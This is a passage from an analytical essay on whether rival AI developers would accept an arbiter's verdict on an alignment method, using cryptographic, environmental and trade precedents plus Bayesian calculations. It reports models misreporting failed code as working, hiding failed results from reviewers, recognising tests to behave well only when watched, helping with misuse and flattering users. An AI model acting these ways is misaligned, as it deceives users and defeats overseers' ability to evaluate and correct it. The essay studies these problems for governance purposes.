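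NIST chose the cipher Rijndael as the Advanced Encryption Standard in October 2000. Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (2000) explain in *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* that NIST had relied on public analysis to judge the ciphers' security and received 136 sets of comments in the final round. NIST rejected a proposal to score the finalists numerically, because people would have argued about the weights. That left room for favouritism, but NIST, an American agency, was hard to accuse of it after choosing a Belgian cipher over IBM's. Bruce Schneier, who helped design the losing finalist Twofish, praised the process in his newsletter.

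The other finalists in NIST's AES competition gave up little by losing, because they had already agreed to waive royalties if they won and no private company had to adopt the winner. The choice has also held up. NIST kept the cipher after its 2021 *Review of the AES*, and nobody has published a practical attack on the full version.

A few years after the contest, NIST approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard that did lasting harm to the agency's reputation. Dual_EC_DRBG generates the random numbers from which computers make secret keys. The NSA supplied the method, along with two fixed points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. The method keeps a secret number *s*. It releases most of the digits of *sQ* as its output, then uses *sP* to make the next secret number. Anyone who knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ* can guess the few missing digits, multiply *sQ* by *d* and get *sP*, because *d*(*sQ*)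 = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*. From then on they can predict every number the method produces.

Critics had noticed the danger before NIST published the standard. Kelsey (2015), writing from inside NIST in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, explains why it went ahead anyway. NIST had relied on the NSA for expertise it lacked, the editors ignored or played down outside comments, and one member of the editing committee championed the method. The standard did include a way to generate new points that nobody could have rigged, but apparently nobody used it.

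In September 2013, news reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had planted the weakness. NIST told people to stop using the method and withdrew its support the following April. A 2014 report by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process*, urged the agency to hire more experts and make sure it could reject the NSA's advice. According to Threatpost, Ron Rivest, a cryptographer who took part in the review, thought that few people might have used the method but that the damage to NIST's credibility was considerable. He wanted a fresh look at every other standard NIST had developed with the NSA.

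The same agency ran both projects within about a decade, so its reputation can't explain why one verdict stayed accepted and the other didn't. Openness alone can't explain it either, because outsiders could read the Dual_EC draft and had found the flaw. In the contest, rivals had every reason to publicise a weakness, and NIST relied on them to find it. With Dual_EC, the editors could disregard a correct objection. NIST has since promised to publish and answer every public comment, and any institute judging A's method could adopt the same rule at once.

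### Where the seeds came from

A set of elliptic curves that NIST standardised in 2000, and that now secure much of the web, also came under suspicion. A computer derives each curve from a starting number, or seed, and the NSA had supplied the seeds without explanation. If the agency knew of a rare weakness, it could have tried seeds until one produced a curve with that weakness. NIST could not allay the suspicion. *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*, by the security engineer Steve Weis, records that NIST answered his freedom-of-information request by saying it had no documents on the subject. The best available explanation was that an NSA employee had made the seeds from a joking English sentence and then forgotten the sentence.

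In October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the puzzle to an internal version of Claude without mentioning that story. The model solved it in under half an hour, according to Faridi's *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (2026). Whoever made the seeds had started an ordinary random-number program with the time on the computer's clock, then tested its output 20 bytes at a time until one candidate gave a suitable curve. For P-256, one of the most widely used curves, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the published seed was the 1,842nd candidate.

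The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda had announced a prize for the answer in 2023. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) reports writing a separate version of the program to verify the result. The seeds are 160 bits long, so they could not match by luck. Valsorda also calculated that the NSA could have had around a billion choices, allowing 16 usable curves for each of the roughly 63 million seconds in two years. The best-known theory of how the agency might have rigged the curves required about 2⁷⁰ choices, roughly a trillion times as many. Nobody knows why the NSA passed over about half of the seeds that seem suitable.

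Most specialists already trusted the curves, so few people had to change their minds. But no committee had to rule on them, and a sceptic could run the program without trusting Anthropic, Claude or the NSA. The NSA could have prevented the controversy by publishing its procedure in 1997. An institute testing A's model could commit to a random method for choosing test tasks, then publish enough afterwards for B to repeat the draw.

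### Using industry's experts on ozone

AES and the seeds were easy cases in one respect, because a cryptographer can check an answer on a laptop. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed governments to cut chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which raised questions that only industry could answer. Companies used these chemicals to cool refrigerators, blow foam, clean circuit boards and put out fires, and any company could argue that no substitute would work.

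The protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel recruited engineers from the companies concerned and grouped them into committees according to how the chemicals were used. On the solvents committee, engineers from electronics firms compared ways to clean circuit boards without CFCs or to avoid cleaning them at all. Manufacturers that doubted these solutions could try them on their own production lines. Fire-protection specialists on another committee found that most uses of halons, the chemicals in some fire extinguishers, were dispensable. In 1992 governments brought the end of halon production in developed countries forward to 1994.

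An expert paid by a chemical company has a conflict of interest. The panel guarded against this mainly by putting people with opposing interests on the same committees. A company that made CFCs wanted to keep selling them, but many of its customers wanted to stop depending on them. Members serve as individuals and don't speak for their employers. Governments adopted a code of conduct for the panel in the 1990s, and in 2012 they added detailed guidelines on disclosing interests and stepping aside. The panel also only advises governments, which make the decisions.

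This committee is a better precedent for borrowing engineers from AI developers than Boeing's work for the FAA is. If a member had made a false claim about a substitute, a competitor on the committee would probably have objected, and the claim would then have proved wrong when a factory used the substitute.

The arrangement worked less well for methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil. Which substitute worked depended on the crop, the pest and the soil, so American strawberry and tomato growers could argue that none worked for them. The United States asked for exemptions for 2005 equal to 39% of its former consumption. The panel's experts reviewed such requests, but governments still had to hold a special meeting in 2004 to negotiate them. The United States received exemptions equal to 35% of its former consumption.

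The panel also considered only harm to the ozone layer. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many refrigerators, don't harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut them too. A panel on alignment could make the same kind of mistake by endorsing a method that reduces lying without checking how else the method changes the model.

The Montreal Protocol's main verdict, that the world could manage without CFCs, has held up. Every UN member state has joined, and scientists can check compliance by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen. Later work traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

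### Beef hormones and a vote of 33 to 29

American farmers give cattle hormones to make them grow faster. The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, banned the practice and from 1989 refused to import the meat. Scientists advising the UN's food and health agencies had concluded that hormone residues in beef were safe if farmers used the drugs properly. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, in which governments vote, was responsible for turning this conclusion into an international standard.

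Codex members rejected the proposed standards in 1991, but in July 1995 they accepted standards for five hormones by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions. The science had changed much less than the consequences of the vote. The World Trade Organization (WTO) had opened that January, and under its rules a country that follows Codex standards is presumed to be acting lawfully, while a stricter country needs a scientific justification. European governments had lost the vote, and although the standards were nominally voluntary, they would now count against those governments in a trade dispute.

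Europe kept its ban, and the United States and Canada took the case to the WTO. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that Europe could aim for more safety than Codex did, but had to base its ban on a risk assessment and had not done so. One scientist had told the WTO that hormones given to cattle would cause perhaps one in every 110,000 cases of breast cancer in women. The judges noted that this estimate was not based on studies of the question. A sceptic can always say that nobody has ruled out a risk that small, and the same is true of rare lies by an AI model.

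Europe refused to lift its ban on hormone-treated beef even after losing the case at the WTO. In 1999 the WTO allowed the United States to retaliate with tariffs on $116.8 million of European goods a year, and Canada with tariffs on C$11.3 million. Europe commissioned new studies, passed a new version of the ban in 2003 and argued that the ban now complied with WTO rules. In 2008 the Appellate Body found that a WTO panel had compromised its fairness by consulting two scientists who had taken part in the earlier UN evaluations of the hormones. Experts who helped write a verdict are well qualified to explain it, but they will have trouble convincing the losing side that they can judge it neutrally.

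Diplomats eased the dispute in 2009 with a deal in which Europe let in more hormone-free beef and the United States began to lift its tariffs. Europe still bans the hormones. The EU also continued to refuse meat produced with ractopamine, another growth drug, after Codex members approved limits for it in 2012 by 69 votes to 67.

A majority vote was a poor way to end this argument, because a close result showed European governments only that other governments disagreed with them. The scientists could estimate the risk, but European governments were also deciding how much risk their voters would accept for cheaper beef, and many of those voters wanted none.

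### Comparing the cases

| Case | In dispute | Who judged | What rivals could check | Cost of accepting | Did the verdict hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | Whether a network could catch secret tests | Experts from both blocs | Data from one underground test | A rival might test in secret | No, it lasted under five months |
| Nuclear monitoring, from 1976 | How to build a working network | Scientists from many countries | Shared data from three trials | Low until governments joined a ban | Yes for the network, but the treaty is not in force |
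| AES | Which cipher to adopt | NIST, after public attacks | The full design of every entry | Lost prestige | Yes |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | Whether the method was safe | NIST, relying on the NSA | The method, but not how the NSA chose its points | Possible exposure to spying | No, NIST withdrew it |
| Curve seeds | Whether the NSA had rigged them | Nobody; anyone could run the program | The whole answer | Almost nothing | Yes so far |
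| Ozone substitutes | Whether industry could do without certain chemicals | Industry and other experts, then governments | Substitutes in their own factories | New equipment, but also new sales | Mostly, with trouble over methyl bromide |
| Beef hormones | Whether residues were safe | UN experts, then a vote of governments | Published studies, but not all company data | An unpopular change in food law | No, Europe still refuses |

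In the cases that went well, a doubter could usually repeat the decisive step. A cryptographer could attack the cipher, and a factory manager could try the new solvent. Doubters of the 1958 experts had no such check because nobody could rerun the Rainier test, and the next few explosions changed the answer. For A and B, this favours a trial on B's own models over a well-written report about A's.

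Settling the rules early seems to help too. NIST published its criteria before it had any entries, whereas the Soviet and American scientists were still choosing which readings to count after they knew which choice would help their governments. But rules made in advance can't anticipate everything, and the Soviets used the wording of the 1958 agreement to justify ignoring better data. A and B would need to agree on how to reach the verdict and on how new evidence could reopen it.

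The scientific body must also know enough to disagree with the best-informed party. NIST's staff didn't know enough to do so when they accepted Dual_EC. On the ozone committees, people with opposing interests supplied the expertise that governments lacked, and that arrangement is probably the more realistic model for AI.

What rivals stand to lose may matter more than any of these factors. They accepted verdicts that did them little harm or gave them something to sell, and resisted verdicts that threatened their security, growers or voters. Better science would not have changed that, though the European beef quota suggests that compensation sometimes can.

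Four histories can't prove any of this. They are famous partly because they went very well or very badly, and disputes in which rivals quietly accepted or ignored a verdict leave fewer records. The explanations also overlap. The AES contest had easy checks, clear rules and low stakes for the losers, so it's unclear which of these persuaded them. The most informative precedent for A and B would be a dispute in which the loser could check everything and still had a great deal to lose, and none of the four quite fits.

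## Whether rival AI developers would accept a verdict

If a scientific body ruled that developer A's method works, developer B could believe the ruling, endorse it in public or adopt the method, and it could do any of these without the others. B might believe the ruling without endorsing it, because an endorsement would help A sell its models and prompt customers to ask why B doesn't use the method. It might praise A's research without adopting the method. Or it might adopt the method because a large customer or an insurer insisted, while privately doubting that it works.

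A verdict makes little difference to the people who use B's models unless B adopts the method. Adoption depends on cost as well as belief, so a refusal to adopt wouldn't prove that B rejects the science. Suppose a working method would be worth $100 million to B, and retraining its models and delaying a release would cost $75 million whether or not the method works. B should then adopt the method only if it thinks the method has more than a 75% chance of working. If A or a government paid a third of the cost, that threshold would fall to 50%.

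### What makes people act on scientific advice

Cash, Clark and colleagues (2003), in *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development*, asked why people act on some environmental research and ignore the rest. They concluded that advice tends to have influence when its audience sees it as credible, relevant and legitimate. Advice is credible if its evidence and arguments are scientifically adequate. It is relevant, or "salient" in their terms, if it bears on a decision the audience has to make. It is legitimate if the people who produced it are seen as unbiased and fair to opposing interests.

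B could reject a verdict for lacking any one of these. It might consider the tests sound but irrelevant because the examiner tested only A's models. Or it might accept the tests as sound and relevant but call them illegitimate because A's engineers helped choose the tasks and B's did not.

The first International AI Safety Report had plenty of credibility when it appeared in January 2025, but governments had other priorities at the Paris summit the next month. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, while the report was discussed in a back room.

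Cash and colleagues also found that efforts to improve one quality often damage another. If B's engineers helped run the test, B would probably see it as more legitimate, but an outside scientist might trust it less. A second year of trials would make the verdict more credible, but by then A would be selling a different model.

### What a pass is worth to a sceptic

A simple calculation shows how much suspicion can weaken a verdict. Suppose B gives A's method a 30% chance of working and would adopt it at 75%. An honest body passes 90% of the techniques that work and 10% of those that don't. By Bayes' rule, a pass from this body should raise B's estimate to

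(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 79%,

which is just enough for B to adopt the method.

Now suppose B thinks there is a 30% chance that the body is captured and passes everything. B would then expect a working method to pass with 93% probability (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3) and a useless one with 37% probability (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3). A pass raises B's estimate of the chance that the method works to only about 52%, so B keeps its money. It also raises B's estimate of the chance that the body is captured from 30% to 56%.

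A captured body would never issue a fail, so B can infer from a fail that the body is honest. B's estimate therefore falls to 4.5% whether or not B had suspected capture.

A may have the opposite suspicion. Suppose A is 80% sure that its method works and thinks there is a 30% chance that the body favours B and would fail anything from A.

| | Before the verdict | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
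| B, trusting the body | 30% | 79% | 4.5% |
| B, suspecting that it passes everything | 30% | 52% | 4.5% |
| A, trusting the body | 80% | 97% | 31% |
| A, suspecting that it fails everything | 80% | 97% | 61% |

A and B start 50 percentage points apart. If both trust the body, a pass narrows the gap to 18 points and a fail narrows it to 26. If both are suspicious, each readily believes the verdict it expected and discounts the other, so a pass only narrows the gap to 45 points and a fail widens it to 57.

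AI developers could doubt the impartiality of existing institutions. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, complained that Matt Clifford had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a British public body that funds research, which she called a "clear conflict of interest". ARIA does not test models for the government, but a rival of Anthropic might still question whether a British body would be impartial. Anthropic might doubt an American body, because the American government has made it suspend access to one of its models.

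The result depends heavily on several assumptions. One is the 75% threshold, at which a pass would persuade B only if B put the chance of capture at about 3% or less. At a threshold of 50%, even the suspicious B would just about adopt the method. Another is that a captured body passes everything. If it passed every working technique but only half of the useless ones, a pass would raise B's confidence that the technique works to 64%. A captured body might also fail a few techniques to look strict, which would make a fail weaker evidence too.

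B can reach 52% without suspecting anyone of dishonesty, because the arithmetic is the same if B trusts the examiner completely but sees a 30% chance that A's model would recognise any test and behave well in it. Rules on money and appointments can reduce the fear that the examiner has been captured, but they don't address the fear that the model can recognise tests.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

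Rival developers can also test each other's models without an arbiter. In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own alignment tests on the other's public models, and they published their findings together that August. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) lists the behaviour they looked for in simulated scenarios, including help with misuse, sabotage, self-preservation and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them when they are wrong). Each company gave the other special access with some of its usual safeguards relaxed.

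Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI found a seriously misaligned model. According to a summary of Anthropic's half of the exercise, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 on most measures. Three other OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, did worse than comparable Claude models, mainly because they were more willing to help with misuse. Techzine reports that this help included detailed instructions for making drugs and biological weapons. The Claude models were more cautious but often sycophantic, and they sometimes confirmed a user's delusions.

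In an OpenAI test that measured factual mistakes, Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models answered many more and made more mistakes. The companies could agree on these numbers and still disagree about which models did better, because that depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer.

Anthropic's praise for OpenAI's o3 is the most convincing part of the exercise, because a biased Anthropic would probably have favoured its own model. A fail from a body suspected of passing everything is credible for the same reason. Anthropic's criticism of GPT-4.1 is weaker evidence on its own, because a biased rival would have published that too. However, VentureBeat reports that both companies found general chat models such as GPT-4.1 easier to misuse than reasoning models. OpenAI had no commercial reason to agree.

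The exercise was still far from a ruling on a method like A's. Like the government institutes, the companies tested only finished models, not training methods. Each used its own tests, developed mostly on its own models, which may have made its results for the other's models less reliable. Each company also decided what to publish about the other. Two rivals in that position might both soften their criticism, since a harsh report invites one in return. There is no sign that they did, but a third company reading the results could not rule it out.

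A developer can also withdraw a rival's access. Techzine reports that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access shortly after the tests, in a dispute over terms of use. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, said the dispute was unrelated to the tests.

OpenAI and Anthropic nearly agreed to another round of testing, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, writes that the deal collapsed after reaching the contracts stage. Poor personal relations in the industry make cooperation harder. Ough (2026), in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, recalls that former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic because they thought OpenAI was commercialising AI too fast, and that Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, calls OpenAI's chief executive "Scam Altman".

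The companies have continued to cooperate in looser ways. In September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, disclosed that the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks, according to *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026). *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes talks between the three about an industry standards body that would test models before release. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed such a body, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision.

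A standards body that several rivals own together might suit A and B, because neither could control it alone. The public would have more reason to worry, since all the members would gain from a lenient test. A small developer outside the group might also fear that the members would write tests only they could afford to pass.

Rivals have a big advantage over a neutral arbiter because their staff have trained large models and want to find each other's mistakes. A company would also have trouble dismissing a result that its own engineers had produced. But a neutral arbiter could give both rivals' models the same tests and publish the results whether or not the companies liked them. It would also have no models of its own to protect from retaliation.

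### When people share the evidence and still disagree

A and B might still disagree even with perfect access to the evidence. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk that AI poses to humanity this century. One group was made up of AI specialists who were worried, and the other was mainly superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, who were not. Over about two months they exchanged arguments and looked for the causes of their disagreement, a method called adversarial collaboration.

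At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group had moved much towards the other.

The institute also had the participants look for questions that would have an answer by 2030 and might change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding is almost exactly the kind of verdict an outside examiner might give. Yet the institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

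The two groups were much closer on longer time scales. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. Ezra Karger, an economist who worked on the project, discusses this result in 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024). The result suggests that much of the dispute was about how quickly the world changes, which no test of a model could have settled in two months.

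There were only 22 participants, and the organisers had picked them because they disagreed. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025) presents the project as an exploration of the limits of adversarial collaboration. A and B have an easier question, because they can count how often a model reports success when its code has failed, whereas nobody can check a forecast for 2100 today. But they also disagree about whether the count applies to real use, or to models much more capable than today's, and that dispute is more like the one between the two groups. An arbiter could probably settle the count but should not expect to settle how widely it applies.

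### People who doubt that a verdict could mean much

Advocates of international scientific assessment think that countries and companies need a common account of the evidence before they can agree on anything else. Several governments and developers endorsed a version of this view in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which calls for "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation" to create trust. The declaration argues that the risks cross borders and that no state, company or international organisation can manage them alone. A developer's own assurances can't create this trust, because its rivals and foreign governments have no reason to accept them.

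Critics can reasonably reply that independence doesn't help much if the measurements are poor. *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) describes better tools for measuring safety as an urgent need. Some companies have promised to let evaluators in, but Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) points out that access alone doesn't guarantee useful results. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about both the science of outside evaluation and the evaluators' independence. Advocates can answer that an assessment would at least officially document the gaps in measurement, and that companies might then pay to fill them.

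Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligent AI built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would kill everyone on Earth. In their view, developers grow AI systems more than they design them. Training rewards good behaviour, but it can leave a system with aims that only happened to produce that behaviour during training. They compare this with evolution, which favoured people who ate energy-rich food but produced people who enjoy artificial sweeteners.

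On Yudkowsky and Soares's view, no present test could justify certifying an alignment technique for superintelligence. Developers can safely test a system only while it is too weak to escape them, but the technique has to work once the system is strong enough to escape, and if it fails there will be no second attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the race towards superintelligence, so they might consider a certificate for one developer's method worse than useless if it reassured people enough to continue.

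Some people who build these models share part of this worry. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher argues that models now recognise their situation so well that developers are losing the ability to test how models would act unwatched. "Models will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not," the researcher writes. If that is right, A's results could look better every year without any improvement in the method.

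In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that an AI with very alien motives could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. In his view, a developer would have to prevent the AI from going rogue when it had a real chance to do so, but would not have to give it perfect human values.

*Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes four steps a developer might take. The developer would first get the AI to follow instructions in situations where it could not do serious harm, and then make sure that it isn't faking good behaviour in them. Next, the developer would study how the AI's behaviour carries over from one kind of safe situation to another, until there are good grounds to predict what it will do in dangerous ones. Finally, the developer would give it instructions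 that rule out going rogue.

Carlsmith's plan makes testing useful again, because evidence from safe situations can support a prediction about dangerous ones. Its weakest step is probably the one about faking, which A and B also disagree about. Whoever is right about superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is much weaker against A's narrow claim. When one of today's coding assistants reports success on broken code, somebody can usually find and fix the mistake, so a wrong certificate would not be catastrophic.

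The British government's testers, who could be asked to issue a verdict, are closer to the pessimists than one might expect. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the AI Security Institute's director and research director, wrote in a letter to the prime minister dated 29 November 2026 that nobody yet knows how to ensure a model always behaves as its developers want. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the letter and gives some of its test results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The model hid failed results from reviewers, and in 85% of runs it suspected that someone was examining it.

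OpenAI has said that the industry has not solved alignment well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026). OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes the company's fixed tests, its monitoring of models in training and in use, and its audits, and explains where each falls short. Rivals might therefore be more willing to accept a verdict that current techniques are not good enough than a verdict that a competitor's technique works.

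Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that whether a model is safe depends largely on who uses it and for what. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a criminal after someone's password. They would put most defences outside the model, for example in the email provider's filters. If they are right, an arbiter could not establish that a model is safe by examining the model alone.

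Dhar and Sedoc (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The Solution to AI’s Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, after several years of building a system of cooperating AI agents that estimates the value of company shares. They consider hard guarantees from the technology "practically impossible" and want governments and companies to control how people use it.

This view is convincing for misuse, where the harm depends on a person's intentions. It is less convincing for deception, which can harm people with good intentions. If a model tells an honest programmer that failing code works, a filter elsewhere can't easily catch the lie. Aviation authorities certify an engine separately from the aircraft, although a good engine can't make a badly designed aircraft safe. An arbiter could do the same for A by ruling on one tendency under stated conditions, which is all a well-worded certificate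 would claim.

### Verdicts that have to cross borders

If A and B are in different countries, their governments' attitudes matter too. The nearest thing to a common position on outside testing is the Paris Call, a declaration from a November 2026 meeting in Paris. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups that signed it on 9 November. The Dutch government's list the next day had nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

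Signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. This would help B a good deal, because B could compare A's results with everyone else's. But developers promise to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices". A developer could refuse almost any particular request without breaking that promise.

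The wording on verification also varied. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch text both include verification among the areas where the participants urgently want results, but the Canadian version leaves it out. The difference may only reflect late editing.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the declaration. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not, although the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak. If OpenAI wanted Anthropic to accept a verdict, it could at least point out that both companies had endorsed outside testing in principle. It could not say the same to Google or a Chinese developer.

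The countries that didn't sign have also changed. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) reports that China signed the statement at the Paris summit of February 2025, while the United States and Britain did not. By the end of 2026, Britain had signed a Paris declaration and China had not. The texts were different, and the earlier one was about open and ethical AI in general, so this doesn't show that either government changed its mind about testing. But it suggests that a developer should be careful about relying on its government's present position.

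Britain now hopes to bring in the governments that stayed away. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham was presenting the country as an honest broker. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham proposes a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, with four principles. People must be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers must be open about risks, independent experts must be able to check how developers manage them, and the public must be confident that AI is a force for good.

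The G20 includes both the United States and China, so it is a better place than Paris to seek an agreement on outside examiners. Burnham has offered other countries the AI Security Institute's expertise, and the institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods.

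The compact is still a proposal, and it doesn't specify who would choose the independent experts or what would happen if two groups of them disagreed. The institute's candour about current methods should make it a more credible examiner. A Chinese developer might still doubt its neutrality, and an American one might resent a foreign government's access to its models.

American and Chinese leaders have discussed AI directly, but not yet in a way that would help A and B much. Axios reported in September 2026 that the two countries would start a dialogue on AI and open a channel for incidents. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details. Bessent said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America no written statement from the talks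 included this. Promising to keep people in control is much easier than letting the other side's examiners test a model, because each government would worry that the examiners were there to copy it.

### A jury picked by both sides

A and B might do better with an arbiter they set up together. Before any training begins, they would agree on the claim, the tasks, the grading rules and how large a drop in lying counts as success. Each would nominate a team of examiners. Each team would separately run the full trial on both A's and B's models, and the teams would publish their results and any disagreements.

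| Feature | Objection it meets | Objection it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Tests fixed in advance | The examiners chose tasks or rules to suit the result | The tasks may miss lies that nobody thought of |
| Examiners nominated by each rival | The body belongs to the other side | Each team may favour the company that picked it |
| Parallel replication | One team made a mistake or was lucky | Both teams may share the same blind spot |
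| Published dissent | The agreed wording hides a real dispute | The loser can quote the dissent and ignore the rest |

The nominations matter most to B. Suppose B fully trusts its own team but thinks there is a 30% chance that A's team would pass anything, and the two teams make their mistakes independently. If both teams pass the method, B's estimate that it works should rise from 30% to about 91%, well above B's threshold. A pass from A's team alone would raise it to 52%.

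A split verdict would leave the two companies much further apart than before they paid for a large experiment. If A's team passed the method and B's team failed it, B's estimate would fall from 30% to about 11%. A, which trusts its own team and suspects B's, would go from 80% to about 93%. The gap between them would grow from 50 points to 83. So the teams would need a procedure for splits, such as comparing their records task by task, as the three government institutes did when their school arithmetic scores differed. If that failed, a third examiner, chosen by the first two teams, could rerun only the disputed tasks.

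Commercial arbitration has long used this structure, in which each side appoints one arbitrator and the two often choose a third. Albert Jan van den Berg (2010) found that in arbitrations between investors and governments, nearly all the dissenting opinions came from the arbitrator appointed by the losing side. Some of those dissents may have been right, and interpreting contracts and treaties leaves arbitrators more room for sympathy than counting lies would. But a reader would learn little from a dissent by B's team if that team was going to dissent anyway. Requiring dissenters to name the tasks or grading decisions they dispute would let others check them.

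Scientists have tried most of this design on a dispute at least as hard as A's and B's. Supporters of two leading theories of consciousness agreed on experiments and predictions in advance, and teams that favoured neither theory collected brain data from 256 people. The Cogitate Consortium, as the group is called, published the results in *Nature* in 2025, and the results contradicted important predictions of both theories. The leading supporters of each theory still kept to it, and argued about how much the failed predictions mattered.

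Setting the tests in advance therefore isn't enough, because a loser can accept the result and deny that it matters. B should also say beforehand what it will do. It might promise to publish a statement accepting the result if both teams pass the method on B's own models, and to use the method in its next major model if the cost stays below an agreed figure. In return, A could promise to withdraw its claim about other developers' models after two fails. Neither company would have to believe the result, but breaking a promise in public would be embarrassing, and a contract could require a payment for doing so.

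The design helps least with a model that recognises tests. Suppose B trusts both teams completely but sees a 30% chance that A's treated model would recognise any test the two could devise. One pass would raise B's confidence to 52%, and a second would raise it only to 55%, because the same model would fool both teams. A and B would gain more by spending part of the budget on reducing that 30%. For instance, the two teams could plant models trained to lie only when they see no sign of a test, and check whether their methods catch these models.
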